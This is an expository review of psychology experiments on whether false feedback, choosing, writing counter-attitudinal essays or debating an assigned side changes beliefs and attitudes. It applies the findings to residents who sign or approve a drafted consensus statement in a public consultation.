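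Nobody asked participants to rate the 12 traits again, so their opinions on those may have shifted. Participants' answers changed in the policy survey, which repeated the same questions, but not in the American experiments, which used a broader question. False feedback may therefore change an answer without changing the larger judgement it seems to support. If the resident signs a statement about weekend closures and explains it well, the organisers shouldn't assume that she now views the council's transport policy more favourably.

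### What witnesses remembered

In the policy survey, people may have changed their answers because they misremembered what they had first marked. Stille, Norin and Sikström tested something related with memories of an event in *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017). Fifty-four people in Lund watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses". The experimenters altered three of each person's answers, discussed them with that person, and then gave out a second questionnaire on the film, in a different format so that people couldn't copy their earlier marks.

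People corrected 61 per cent of the false answers. Of the false answers they accepted, 68 per cent changed in the direction of the alteration on the second questionnaire, while 19 per cent of unaltered answers changed in any direction. These figures exclude eight people who suspected a trick and two statements that proved ambiguous. Some of the changes were from a definite answer to "don't know", so not every change was a false memory.

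As in the policy survey, the accepted answers were not a random selection, and people may have been less sure of them from the start. The main comparison covers only about 40 accepted alterations and 52 corrected ones. If people later changed the corrected answers about as often as the unaltered ones, roughly 40 per cent of all altered answers ended up different, against 19 per cent without the trick. That is still a large effect, but it was measured without a delay.

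Stille and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Sagana and colleagues that included a delay. Participants watched staged crimes and picked people out of photo line-ups. The researchers then swapped some of their picks for other people. When participants chose again 24 hours later, only two of 37 picked someone different, and neither picked the person the researchers had swapped in. But participants had accepted at most 6 per cent of the swaps, so there was little false belief that could have lasted.

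None of this directly tests whether people forget their old opinions. Stille and colleagues asked people what happened in the film, not what they had marked on the first questionnaire. A person could remember her original answer and still decide, after the discussion, that the man had probably worn glasses.

### Holidays and the trouble with equal ratings

The longest follow-up in this area lasted about three years, but it involved people's own choices and no false feedback. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked students in London to rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to go there. Nineteen then made imaginary choices between pairs of destinations, most of which they had rated equally. A few minutes later, they gave higher ratings to the places they had picked, and the nine who returned about three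 years later still did.

Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that experiments of this kind can produce the same pattern even when nobody's preferences have changed. This evidence that choosing something makes people like it more for years is therefore weaker than it looks.

Suppose a student's real liking for Lisbon is 4.5 and for Oslo 3.5, and neither ever changes. Her ratings vary a little from day to day, and on the first day she happens to give both cities a 4. When she has to choose, she picks Lisbon because she likes it more. The next time she rates them, her answers will on average be 4.5 and 3.5. Her liking is the same as before, and her choice reflected a preference that the first ratings didn't show. But because the gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 1, the choice appears to have raised her liking for Lisbon and lowered it for Oslo.

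These errors do not cancel out across people. A student who prefers Oslo will pick Oslo, and her ratings will spread in favour of Oslo. The researchers subtract the rating of the rejected city from that of the chosen one, so both students add to the apparent effect. It survives even if people sometimes choose the city they like less. If they pick their real favourite 80 per cent of the time, the average gap is

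0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

Chen and Risen tested this by having one group rate everything twice before choosing. The choice could not have affected either rating, but the second ratings had still spread apart in favour of the options people went on to choose. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that researchers can isolate the effect of choosing by subtracting this spread from the one they find in the usual order, where the choice comes between the two ratings. Some experiments with this control found no effect of choosing, some found only that people came to like the rejected option less, and others found only that they came to like the chosen option more.

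Signatures can create the same illusion. Imagine that the resident's settled view of the street closure is about 5.5, but she marked 4 on the first survey because she had just been stuck behind a delivery van. She signs the statement because she is mildly in favour, and a month later she marks 5 or 6. Her rating has gone up and stayed up, but not because she signed. Anyone who simply compares signers' ratings before and after signing will mistake recoveries like hers for an effect of the signature.

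Sharot and colleagues knew about the problem and included two checks. In a second group of 20 students, a computer made the choices at random, and these choices had no effect on ratings. About three years later, after all the ratings, nine students from this group chose for themselves. The places they picked had already gone up in their second ratings, years earlier, as Chen and Risen would predict. But the rise was smaller than in the group that had chosen at the start, so the researchers concluded that choosing had some effect of its own.

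That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. A choice made three years late is a poor guide to what someone preferred at the time, so the control group probably underestimates how much of the early rise came from existing preferences. Existing preferences could also explain a difference that lasts three years. A student who preferred Lisbon all along would still rate it higher after that time, whether or not she had ever chosen it. The delayed comparison also has only nine people in each group.

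### Swapped faces

False feedback avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which option the person seems to have chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues made this argument in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013) and tested it. Forty people, mostly students, looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and they explained why they had picked it. They rated both faces, later chose again from the same pairs, and finally rated all the faces one at a time.

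With the untouched pairs, people chose the same face again 93 per cent of the time, so their preferences were fairly stable over the session. With the swapped pairs, including the third of swaps that people noticed, they chose their original face only 57 per cent of the time. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 44 per cent, so more than half the time they chose the face they had turned down.

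Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, pointed out a weakness in how this experiment collected ratings. People always rated the face in their hand before the other one. If they tended to score the first face higher, perhaps to save effort, that score could have influenced all their later answers.

Taya and colleagues therefore moved the ratings to a separate task in which the faces appeared one at a time in random order. They tested 32 people in Singapore on 20 pairs of faces. For ten pairs, people only chose a face. For five, they also typed an explanation of their real choice, and for the other five they explained a swapped one. People rated the faces about six minutes later, and 25 rated them again online after an average of 16 days. The table shows how much higher these 25 people rated the face they had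 originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations.

| What people did after choosing | Gap after minutes | Gap after about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

At first, explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference and explaining a swapped one weakened it. Two weeks later, both effects had disappeared, and people still preferred the faces they had originally chosen by about the same amount in all three conditions. With only 25 people, the experiment could have missed a small remaining effect, but the change between the two sessions was statistically significant (p = .001).

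A week after the policy survey, between a third and two-thirds of the shift remained, even across all altered answers. The shift may last longer for policies than for faces because people can remember an argument about school reform and meet the subject again in the news, while they have little to think about in a stranger's face. But the Singapore follow-up came more than a week later than the Swedish one, and participants there typed their explanations alone instead of giving them to an experimenter. The two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

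### Choosing before knowing

Another way to stop a choice from revealing a preference is to have people choose before they know the options. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 20 people made a blind choice between two faces they had rated equally. Their ratings rose for the faces they turned out to have chosen and stayed about the same for the others. They could not have used their own taste, so the choice itself must have made some difference.

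*When Flexibility Is Stable* applied the same idea to smells and followed people for longer. In its first two experiments, people chose between odours in the usual way and still rated the chosen ones higher a week later, but Chen and Risen's objection could apply to those results. In the third, people chose before smelling anything. Their ratings still shifted, and the shift lasted.

So a choice can have a lasting effect without any deception, at least on minor preferences. The shift may have lasted with smells but faded with swapped faces because the face experiments worked against an existing preference. People who had liked the other face more could go back to liking it once they forgot the swap, but people who chose an odour before smelling it had no earlier opinion to go back to. If the same is true of signatures, signing should have a more lasting effect on people who had hardly thought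 about the question beforehand than on people who already leaned the other way.

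## Writing an essay for the other side

In the false-feedback experiments, people defended a position because they thought it was theirs. In induced-compliance experiments, a researcher gets people to say or write something they know they disagree with, then measures whether their attitude has changed. A resident who approves a model's draft also knows that the words are not hers, so in this respect she is more like these participants than the Swedish ones.

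For decades, psychologists treated induced compliance, in which people are led to argue against their own views, as some of the best evidence that people change their attitudes to relieve cognitive dissonance. Most believed this happened only when people felt free to refuse. When 39 laboratories ran the experiment together, arguing for the other side shifted attitudes slightly, but the shift was no larger when people were free to refuse.

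### From a paid lie to a voluntary essay

In Festinger and Carlsmith's early induced-compliance experiment, students paid one dollar to call dull tasks fun later rated the tasks higher than students paid twenty. The experimenter acted embarrassed when he asked for the favour, as if his regular assistant had just let him down and he had never had to do this before. Only three of the 51 students he asked refused. As he walked each student to the final interview, he remarked that most people found the tasks quite interesting, which gave students an easy way to revise their opinions. All three groups heard this remark, so it can't explain why the groups' ratings differed, but it may have made the change larger.

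Payment was an awkward way to vary how much justification people had for lying because, as Schlenker and colleagues argued, a large sum can also look like a bribe. From the late 1960s, researchers increasingly varied people's freedom to refuse instead. They had people write a short essay against their own view, reminding some that they could say no and simply telling the others to write. According to dissonance theory, being told to write justifies the essay, as the twenty dollars justified the lie, and leaves less conflict to resolve. People who could have refused should therefore change their attitudes more.

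An experiment by Croyle and Cooper in 1983 seemed to confirm this strongly. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 30 students who had said some weeks earlier that they opposed an alcohol ban on campus. Ten wrote in favour of the ban after hearing that they could refuse, ten wrote in favour because they were told to, and ten freely wrote against it. The students who freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes more than the others, with an effect size (d) of 2.40. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect that large would put the average student in one group above about 99 per cent of the students in the other. Typical effects in social psychology are between 0.3 and 0.45.

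Ten people per group was normal for this research. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) covers about a hundred experiments that used essays and varied how much choice people had, with a median of 13.5 people per condition. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans before collecting data, and only two experiments had public data.

Small groups make estimates imprecise, and they can also make published effects look too large. With 13 or 14 people in each of two groups, a difference is usually statistically significant only if d is about 0.8 or more. If the true effect were 0.4, about four experiments in five would miss it, and the fifth would have to overestimate it to reach significance. Vaidis and colleagues cite two reviews of induced-compliance research that put the average effect at 0.81 and 0.51. The higher figure is about what we would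 expect if journals had published mainly significant results. That was a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people, though it doesn't prove the effect was an illusion.

### Thirty-nine laboratories and a tuition increase

Vaidis and colleagues recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries. They had calculated that 1,760 would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects of only 0.20 and 0.25 in all their main tests. Reviewers approved the design and the planned analysis before anyone collected data.

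In most laboratories, students first filled in an online survey about university life. One question measured how much they agreed that their university should raise tuition fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). About two weeks later they came to the laboratory, did an unrelated task and then read that a university committee was looking into a substantial fee increase. The laboratory in Norway used harder exams as the topic instead, and the one in Iran used classes at six in the morning.

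Two of the three groups read that the committee had enough arguments against the increase and needed arguments in favour. The third group, which wrote the neutral essay, suggested topics for future committees. This group is a better comparison than the one Croyle and Cooper used, students who argued for their own side, because defending your own view may strengthen it and make the gap between the groups look bigger.

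Before writing, each student called the experimenter over. The experimenter simply told students in one of the groups arguing for higher fees to begin. Students in the other, and in the neutral group, heard that taking part was completely voluntary and were asked whether they were willing. Those who agreed signed and dated a form confirming that they would get their payment or course credit whether or not they wrote anything. They then had up to five minutes to type three short paragraphs.

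The question about fees came straight afterwards. The table gives the group averages, including two ratings of how students had felt while writing.

| | Argued for higher fees, reminded they could refuse | Argued for higher fees, told to write | Wrote a neutral essay, reminded they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude about two weeks before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
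| Attitude straight after writing (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among students with both ratings | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder clearly made students feel freer, but the attitudes of the two groups that argued for higher fees changed by almost the same amount (d = 0.02). The margin of error rules out a difference much larger than 0.2 points on the nine-point scale. Writing the arguments did have an effect, since students who freely argued for higher fees changed about half a point more than students who freely wrote about something else (d = 0.31, 95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.41).

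Students who wrote the neutral essay also became less opposed to higher fees, so arguing for the increase caused only about half of the one-point shift. The neutral group too had read that a committee was considering an increase, which may have made the idea seem less outrageous. Without this group, the essay's effect would have appeared about twice as large as it was.

The students still opposed higher fees, with an average of 2.6, far below the midpoint of 5. On a scale from 0 to 100, the essay's own effect would be between 6 and 7 points, about half the immediate shift across all altered answers in the Swedish policy survey. The comparison is rough because students oppose tuition fees more strongly than most people oppose subsidised fridges. Vaidis and colleagues didn't ask about fees again on a later day, so nobody knows whether this half-point effect lasted.

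The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, and averaging answers to four questions about fees gave the same pattern as using one question. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to use the data to test whether the effect depends on a student's culture.

### Students who refused to argue the other side

Some students refused to write or argued against the increase anyway. Earlier researchers usually dropped such people, who could make up about a fifth of those asked to argue against their own view. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because they were probably the most firmly opposed and the least likely to change.

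They then repeated the analysis the old way, dropping these students. This removed 11 per cent of those who had been reminded they could refuse but only 6 per cent of those who had been told to write. The gap in attitude change between the two groups rose from 0.03 to 0.09 points, a bias in the direction dissonance theory predicts. The gap was still too small to be significant, but the same practice could matter more in an experiment with ten people per group.

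The main analysis left out randomised students who guessed the study's purpose or did not expect to be at the same university the next year. It also left out one laboratory that lost more than half its students to interruptions and refusals. The three groups kept similar shares of their members, between 77 and 80 per cent, so these exclusions probably didn't create the main result.

The form that some students signed is the closest this experiment comes to a signature on a group statement. Students who were told to write did not sign the form, yet their attitudes changed just as much. This is only weak evidence about ratification, because the form recorded that students understood the task and whether they would let the committee see their arguments, but did not ask them to agree with those arguments.

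### Did students without a choice feel free anyway?

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write had not felt very constrained. Their average rating of how free they felt was 4.44, close to the middle of the scale and higher than in the earlier studies the critics had examined. If these students also felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and the experiment would have compared two groups with the same motive to change.

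Sleegers and colleagues replied by examining a larger set of 61 studies that had measured felt freedom. Among people who supposedly had no choice, it was indeed lower in most of the studies but even higher in nine, and researchers had still interpreted the results of those nine as support for dissonance theory.

The objection also depends on how felt freedom affects attitude change, which dissonance researchers have never settled. If more freedom produces more change, the reminder should have had some effect, because it raised felt freedom by two points. The objection is stronger if dissonance reaches full strength once felt freedom passes some threshold, and both groups were above it. But then it would be hard to find anyone below the threshold in a modern laboratory, where consent forms tell everyone they may leave, or in a public consultation, where nobody has to sign.

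The exchange also covered the pandemic, a nervous experimenter in a training video, the length of the essays and the unrelated task at the start. Sleegers and colleagues replied that unease about the pandemic should also have removed the effect of writing the arguments, but it didn't. They added that if a short task beforehand is enough to remove the effect of choice, that effect can hardly matter in ordinary life, where people have always just been doing something else. That seems right, and it applies to someone who opens a consultation email between two meetings.

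Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) raised a different challenge in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, which reanalysed the replication data. They compared students by how free they reported feeling rather than by assigned group. Among students who argued for higher fees, only those who felt free moved towards the position they had defended. Pauer and colleagues took this as a sign that feeling free matters, even if the experimenter's reminder doesn't.

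But nobody assigned students to feel free, so felt freedom could be correlated with attitude change without influencing it. Both could depend on how strongly a student objected to higher fees in the first place. For example, half the students might mildly dislike higher fees, feel free while writing and move 1.5 points, while the other half detest higher fees, feel pushed into writing and move 0.5. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility and also note that students who wrote the neutral essay showed the opposite pattern, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

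The order of the questions is also a problem, because students rated their freedom after giving their attitude to fees. A student who had just noticed that she was less opposed to fees may have concluded that she had written the essay willingly. The reanalysis is a reasonable basis for a new experiment, but the randomised comparison is better evidence about the effect of being free to refuse.

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary on the exchange, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. These experiences are long and demanding, so they are only loosely related to signing a statement.

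### Why arguing for higher fees made students less opposed

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the effect of writing the arguments tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. The replication article says more cautiously that the result might fit Festinger's original theory, which was about inconsistency, since other psychologists made choice central later.

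But in Festinger and Carlsmith's formula, being told to write is an outside reason to write, which lowers the dissonance. So the original theory also predicts less attitude change among students who were told to write, unless being told hardly counted as a reason.

The ratings of discomfort are a more direct test of whether unease drove the change in attitude. Arguing for higher fees made students more uncomfortable than writing a neutral essay (d = 0.22) and considerably more conflicted (d = 0.58). Afterwards, students who had freely argued for higher fees were 0.46 points more favourable to them than students who had written a neutral essay. If unease drove this gap, it should shrink when the analysis compares students who felt equally uneasy. Instead, it grew to 0.51 points after adjusting for discomfort and 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. Among students who freely argued for higher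 fees, those who felt worst were also the most opposed afterwards.

Dissonance theorists could reply that students rated their discomfort after giving their attitude, so those who had come round may already have felt better and remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Strong opposition to the position they defended may also have made some students feel worse and change less, which would hide any benefit of changing. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to settle this. Still, students felt discomfort with the essay, but the data provide no evidence that it caused the change.

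The same result about choice is also a problem for self-perception theory. An onlooker would learn little about a student's opinion from an essay she was told to write, so she shouldn't learn much about it from the essay either. Vaidis and colleagues count the discomfort as further evidence against the theory, which doesn't involve any. This argument is weaker, because people can dislike a task and still draw conclusions from having done it. A better objection is that these students had clear opinions about fees and little need to infer them from an essay.

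Altered memory is unlikely here, because students were told to argue for one side whatever they personally thought and so had little reason to mistake the assigned position for their own opinion. However, nobody asked them to recall their answers from two weeks before. A wish to look consistent can't be ruled out, since students reported their attitudes in the same sitting as they wrote their essays. But those who were told to write had a ready excuse for what they wrote, so they should have felt less need to report a milder opinion.

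The remaining explanation, self-persuasion, fits best. Students who were told to argue for higher fees had to think of just as many reasons as those who could refuse, while students who wrote about other topics didn't have to think of any. Someone who had never considered what the money might pay for could become slightly less hostile after spending five minutes looking for reasons. But the support for this explanation is mostly that the alternatives fit worse. No group read somebody else's arguments for higher fees, so we can't tell whether students had to produce the arguments themselves to change their attitudes. Raters scored how persuasive the essays were, but the replication article doesn't analyse whether students with better arguments changed more.

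If self-persuasion is the right explanation, residents could be persuaded more by filling in a comment box that asks only for reasons to approve a compromise text than by signing the text, though this is an inference from essays on tuition fees. The result also suggests that telling residents they are free to refuse won't by itself protect them from being persuaded, although organisers should tell them anyway.

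### People who don't notice that they have changed

Vaidis and colleagues could measure change because they had recorded students' earlier answers. Asking people afterwards how their views have changed may not work. In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, Bem and McConnell (1970) had people give an opinion and later write an essay against it. Those asked to recall their original opinion tended to remember it as matching their attitude after the essay.

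Bem took this as evidence against dissonance, since someone who thinks she has always held her present view has no inconsistency to feel bad about. But the experiment doesn't quite rule out dissonance, because people recalled their earlier attitude after writing the essay. They may have felt a conflict while writing, changed their minds to relieve it and then forgotten their original view. The experiment was also small, with 48 people in three conditions.

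Whichever theory is right, organisers need to record each person's answer before showing them the draft, because they can't recover it by asking later. Suppose the resident moves from 4 to 6 after signing and the city asks whether the statement changed her mind. She may honestly say that she has always been mildly in favour. If most signers say this, it will look as though they already held the views in the text, even if the text changed their minds.

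Researchers could also show people their first answer again before asking them to sign. Greenwald (1975) explains why dissonance and self-perception theories make opposite predictions about such reminders. In dissonance theory, people change their attitudes to relieve a conflict, so reminding them of their original attitude should make the conflict more obvious and increase the change. In self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, so the reminder should reduce the change by giving them better evidence of what they think.

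Under either theory, a resident checking a draft can use the reminder to compare the text with what she said before. The reminder's effect on her attitude would be harder to interpret. A smaller change might mean that she had relied on her earlier answer as evidence, or that she didn't want to contradict herself in front of the organisers.

The replication offers weak evidence on this. About 1,100 of the students in the analysis of attitudes after writing had no earlier rating of fees on record, and the essay had much the same effect on them as on the others. So having answered the question a couple of weeks earlier didn't seem to make students' attitudes harder to change. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which students would have an earlier rating, and answering one question in an earlier survey is a much weaker reminder than seeing the answer next to the draft.

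### Positions people can accept

Most students reject a tuition increase, whereas someone writing a compromise text looks for wording that most people can accept. *Dissonance and self-perception* is about this difference. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper divided the positions on an issue into a latitude of acceptance, which contains all those a person finds acceptable, and a latitude of rejection, which contains those she finds objectionable. A resident might prefer to close the high street on Sundays only, accept closing it all weekend and reject closing it every day. If she signed a statement in favour of weekend closure, she would be committing to a position that isn't her first choice but is within her latitude of acceptance.

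When the position was acceptable, people in their experiment changed their attitudes even if they could blame any unease on something else. If the same applies to a compromise text, a resident could sign it without discomfort and still shift from favouring Sundays towards favouring the whole weekend.

The evidence for this is weaker than its prominence in the debate suggests. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's experiment had 48 people in six conditions, or eight in each, according to the list compiled by Sleegers and colleagues. A simple comparison between two groups of eight reaches significance only if d is more than 1. The experiment also measured attitude change against people who had been given little choice, and the large replication found no difference between high and low choice for a position that students rejected. If stressing choice doesn't reliably produce attitude change, experiments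 that use it to separate the two theories provide much weaker evidence.

The replication can't show whether the effect exists for positions people already find acceptable. Its students began at an average of 1.6 out of 9, so few of them can have found higher fees acceptable. People who already find a compromise reasonable may be easier to persuade because they have less reason to resist, but their attitudes also have less room to change before they fully agree. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's experiment is too small to show which tendency is stronger.

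## Debaters given a side by lot

Competitive debaters argue about many topics against opponents, unlike the students who wrote about tuition fees, who all argued about one topic unopposed. A random draw decides which side the debaters take. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this draw to test whether people come to believe the case they have to make. The two sides disagreed slightly about the facts before anyone had spoken, and an hour of hearing each other's arguments did not clearly reduce the disagreement.

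### Four tournaments

The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at two tournaments held in person in 2019 and two held online during the pandemic. In each debate, two teams of two argue for a motion (the proposition) and two argue against it (the opposition). One motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without researching the topic, and then debate for about an hour.

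They filled in a survey at the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions. In every round they filled in another between preparing and speaking, and a third after the debate but before the judges announced the result. The surveys covered 19 motions and had three main measures:

- **Facts.** Debaters estimated how likely a statement was to be true, from 0 to 100. Each statement would help one side if it were true, such as a claim about how many British people thought the EU's passport-free travel area did the UK more harm than good.
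- **Confidence.** They estimated how likely the proposition was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Leaving out their own room meant that they were judging the case and not their own skill.
- **Donations.** They divided money between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side, such as a group campaigning for free movement. This is the closest of the three to an attitude, because it has no correct answer.

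Debaters could win a prize for accurate answers to the questions on facts and confidence. If r is the probability someone reports, as a number from 0 to 1, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, her chance of winning was

1 − (R − r)².

Under this rule, people have the best chance of winning the prize if they report what they actually believe. Someone who thinks a statement is 63 per cent likely to be true has a 76.7 per cent chance of winning if she reports 63 per cent, but only a 69.9 per cent chance if she reports 89 per cent. The prize was 30 euros at the in-person tournaments and either 5 or 50 euros online. The researchers drew one or two of each person's answers for payment.

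Debaters also know that their side was drawn by lot, so they have no reason to take it as evidence of who is right. In experiments where a researcher chooses the side, participants may suspect that the researcher picked it because the evidence supports it.

### How far the sides moved apart

At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for and against each motion held the same factual beliefs on average. The table shows the gap between the two groups' beliefs once they knew their side. A positive number means proposition debaters leaned further towards the proposition.

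| | Gap before the debate | Effect size (d) before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

These gaps are between people who argued opposite sides, so the average debater moved only about half as far. If both sides moved equally, the effect on factual beliefs was a d of about 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the tuition-fee essays. Both sides probably did move, because judges at the online tournaments, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend, averaged 54.6, between the two sides' averages of 51.5 and 60.5.

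The experiment shows fairly clearly that debaters changed what they thought was true, but the evidence that they changed what they favoured, which comes from donations, is much weaker. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the paper based on the two in-person tournaments, reported that debaters became more willing to give to causes on their side. The online tournaments showed no such shift before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that debaters rushed the question, which was the last and most complicated one in a five-minute survey. After the debate, the gap across all four tournaments was a fifth of a step, or roughly 20 cents. This was statistically significant, but not when the researchers excluded people who had guessed what the study was about.

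The average of the three effects is about a fifth of the average in the seven laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues compare with theirs. Journals may have favoured large results, and laboratory researchers may have chosen topics on which people's views are easy to change. Topic certainly matters, since the effect on factual beliefs ranged from −0.28 to 0.83 standard deviations across the motions the researchers list. It was largest for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. An experiment on a single topic, such as tuition fees, could easily have produced an effect anywhere in that range.

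### After an hour of opposing arguments

After the debate, the gap between the two sides' factual beliefs narrowed from 7.2 points to 5.1. The gap in confidence widened from 6.9 to 7.9 at the online tournaments, the only ones where the researchers measured confidence after the debate. Neither change was significant. The estimate for factual beliefs is so imprecise that the debate might have closed most of the gap or widened it by a point or two, so the experiment doesn't rule out that hearing the other side brings people closer together.

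Debaters listened to the other side's arguments, and those online could list 2.8 of them on average before the debate and 3.5 after it. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also seemed to converge, as the gap between their factual beliefs fell from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing the side people had drawn but not their politics, since many were arguing against their own political leanings. This is plausible, though by a rough calculation the political gap could also have narrowed by chance.

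A tournament is also an unusually poor setting for finding agreement. Debaters don't win by conceding points, and they answered the survey moments after spending an hour refusing to concede any. Schwardmann and colleagues say their results may not apply to groups trying to reach a consensus, as residents drafting a common statement are supposed to do.

Every debater both prepared a case and faced opponents, so the tournaments can't show how much facing opponents added to the effect of preparing. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) can separate the two. Its 203 participants argued about divisive issues such as abortion, either in a debate or by writing persuasive statements alone. In each format, some argued for their own side and others for the opposing one.

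### The next day

On the second day of the online tournaments, 254 debaters again answered the factual questions from the opening survey. The answers of those who had argued for a motion were still 4.1 points more favourable to it than the answers of those who had argued against it.

Schwardmann and colleagues describe this as 80 per cent of the gap after the debates, but they compare the online tournaments with the average for all four. In the online tournaments alone, the gap was 7.8 points before the debates and 6.1 after them, so about 52 per cent of the first gap and 67 per cent of the second remained. These percentages all have wide margins of error. Repeating the opening questions may also have encouraged people to repeat their opening answers, which would make the effect look less durable than it was.

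The tournaments lasted two days, and the researchers could not contact debaters afterwards. The shift in factual beliefs lasted overnight and through at least one debate on another topic, but nobody knows whether it lasted beyond the tournament. The final survey did not ask about donations, so there is no evidence on how long any change in attitudes lasted.

Other research suggests that preparing to talk to others can help attitude change last for months. *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set* reports four experiments in which 208 students and 300 other adults read a persuasive message. Some expected to pass its contents on, while others expected to receive more information or had no particular instructions. Two to five months later, those who had expected to pass it on had kept more of their attitude change. Like the debaters, they had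 a reason to organize the arguments, although they had not drawn a side to defend.

### Speakers and their listeners

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King designed an experiment that can show whether people have to produce arguments themselves to be persuaded by them, which neither the debates nor the tuition-fee essays can do. *How To Make People Change Their Own Minds* describes how one person gave a talk while two others listened, and then a listener gave the next talk on a different topic. The speaker and listeners encountered the same arguments in the same words, so the arguments alone could not explain a difference between them. Because they swapped roles, the comparison was not simply between talkative people and quiet ones.

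Festinger and Carlsmith reported that people who improvised changed their opinions more than those who listened or read from a script. Anyone who speaks for a position publicly associates herself with it, so if that association were enough to change opinions, script readers should have changed as much as improvisers.

The speakers might have concentrated harder than the listeners. Even so, the result suggests that people gain something from making an argument that they wouldn't gain from hearing it. A resident who reads and signs a draft is more like the listeners, or the people reading from a script, than the improvisers.

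### A one-sided list of reasons

One explanation for the debaters' shift is biased search. A person looks mainly for reasons on one side, then judges the question by what she has found, as if she had looked equally hard on both.

Suppose the resident can think of two reasons for closing the high street and four against. She draws the side in favour and spends 12 of her 15 minutes of preparation looking for reasons to support it, finding four more. In the other three minutes, she anticipates her opponents' arguments and finds one more reason against. She now has six reasons for and five against, so the share of her reasons that favour closure has risen from 33 to 55 per cent.

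Her neighbour starts with the same six reasons but draws the other side. He divides his time the opposite way and ends with three reasons for and eight against, so 27 per cent of his reasons are in favour. Although they began with identical lists and found only good reasons, they are now 28 percentage points apart.

Both of them found one new reason every three minutes, whichever side they were searching, so their searches gave them no evidence that one side had more reasons in its favor. It is a mistake to count the reasons without allowing for the time spent looking for them, but someone could do this without wanting to deceive anyone, including herself.

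The example also shows why Greenwald disliked the older name for this idea, "biased scanning". The resident started with a list that leaned against the closure, and arguing for it left her with a more balanced one. Her neighbour, who argued for what he already thought, ended up with a more lopsided list. Greenwald found a similar pattern in his experiment on college education, where he compared his essay writers with 48 students who did not expect to write anything. Students expecting to argue against their own view were less partisan in judging the arguments than this comparison group. Those expecting to defend their view were more partisan, although that increase could have been chance. Greenwald also suspected that this open-mindedness applied only to arguments people had not already learned to reject, so it might have little effect on a familiar issue.

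A 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison, suggests that knowing your side affects what you take from the same material. Pairs of people read about a fictitious lawsuit and then negotiated over it. Pairs who learned their sides before reading disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned them afterwards, by about 1.1 standard deviations. A replication published in 2019 found a smaller effect, about 0.65 standard deviations.

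The debaters prepared one-sidedly, coming up with an average of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs, 44 per cent of the gap in confidence and 58 per cent of the gap in donations, although the gap in donations may not exist. The draw determined only people's sides, not how many arguments they found, so these estimates are valid only if nothing else influenced both the arguments and the answers.

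The number of arguments seems to matter very little for factual beliefs. Among people on the same side, how lopsided their lists of arguments were was barely related to their beliefs (the correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After the debate, arguments for the debaters' own side fell from 57.0 to 54.5 per cent of those they could list, but the gap in confidence did not shrink. Debaters may have given more weight to their own arguments than to their opponents', which counting arguments wouldn't show.

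Debaters with above-average experience shifted their factual beliefs less than half as much as the others did, but their confidence shifted just as much. They might learn to correct for one-sided preparation. The effect is known in the debating community, since judges predicted it with reasonable accuracy, but knowing about it may not protect people much against it.

### Did they believe it?

Debaters want to win, so their answers may have been part of preparing for the debate. Someone about to argue that free movement was a mistake might overrate a statistic that helps her side, without believing it, because she is already playing her role.

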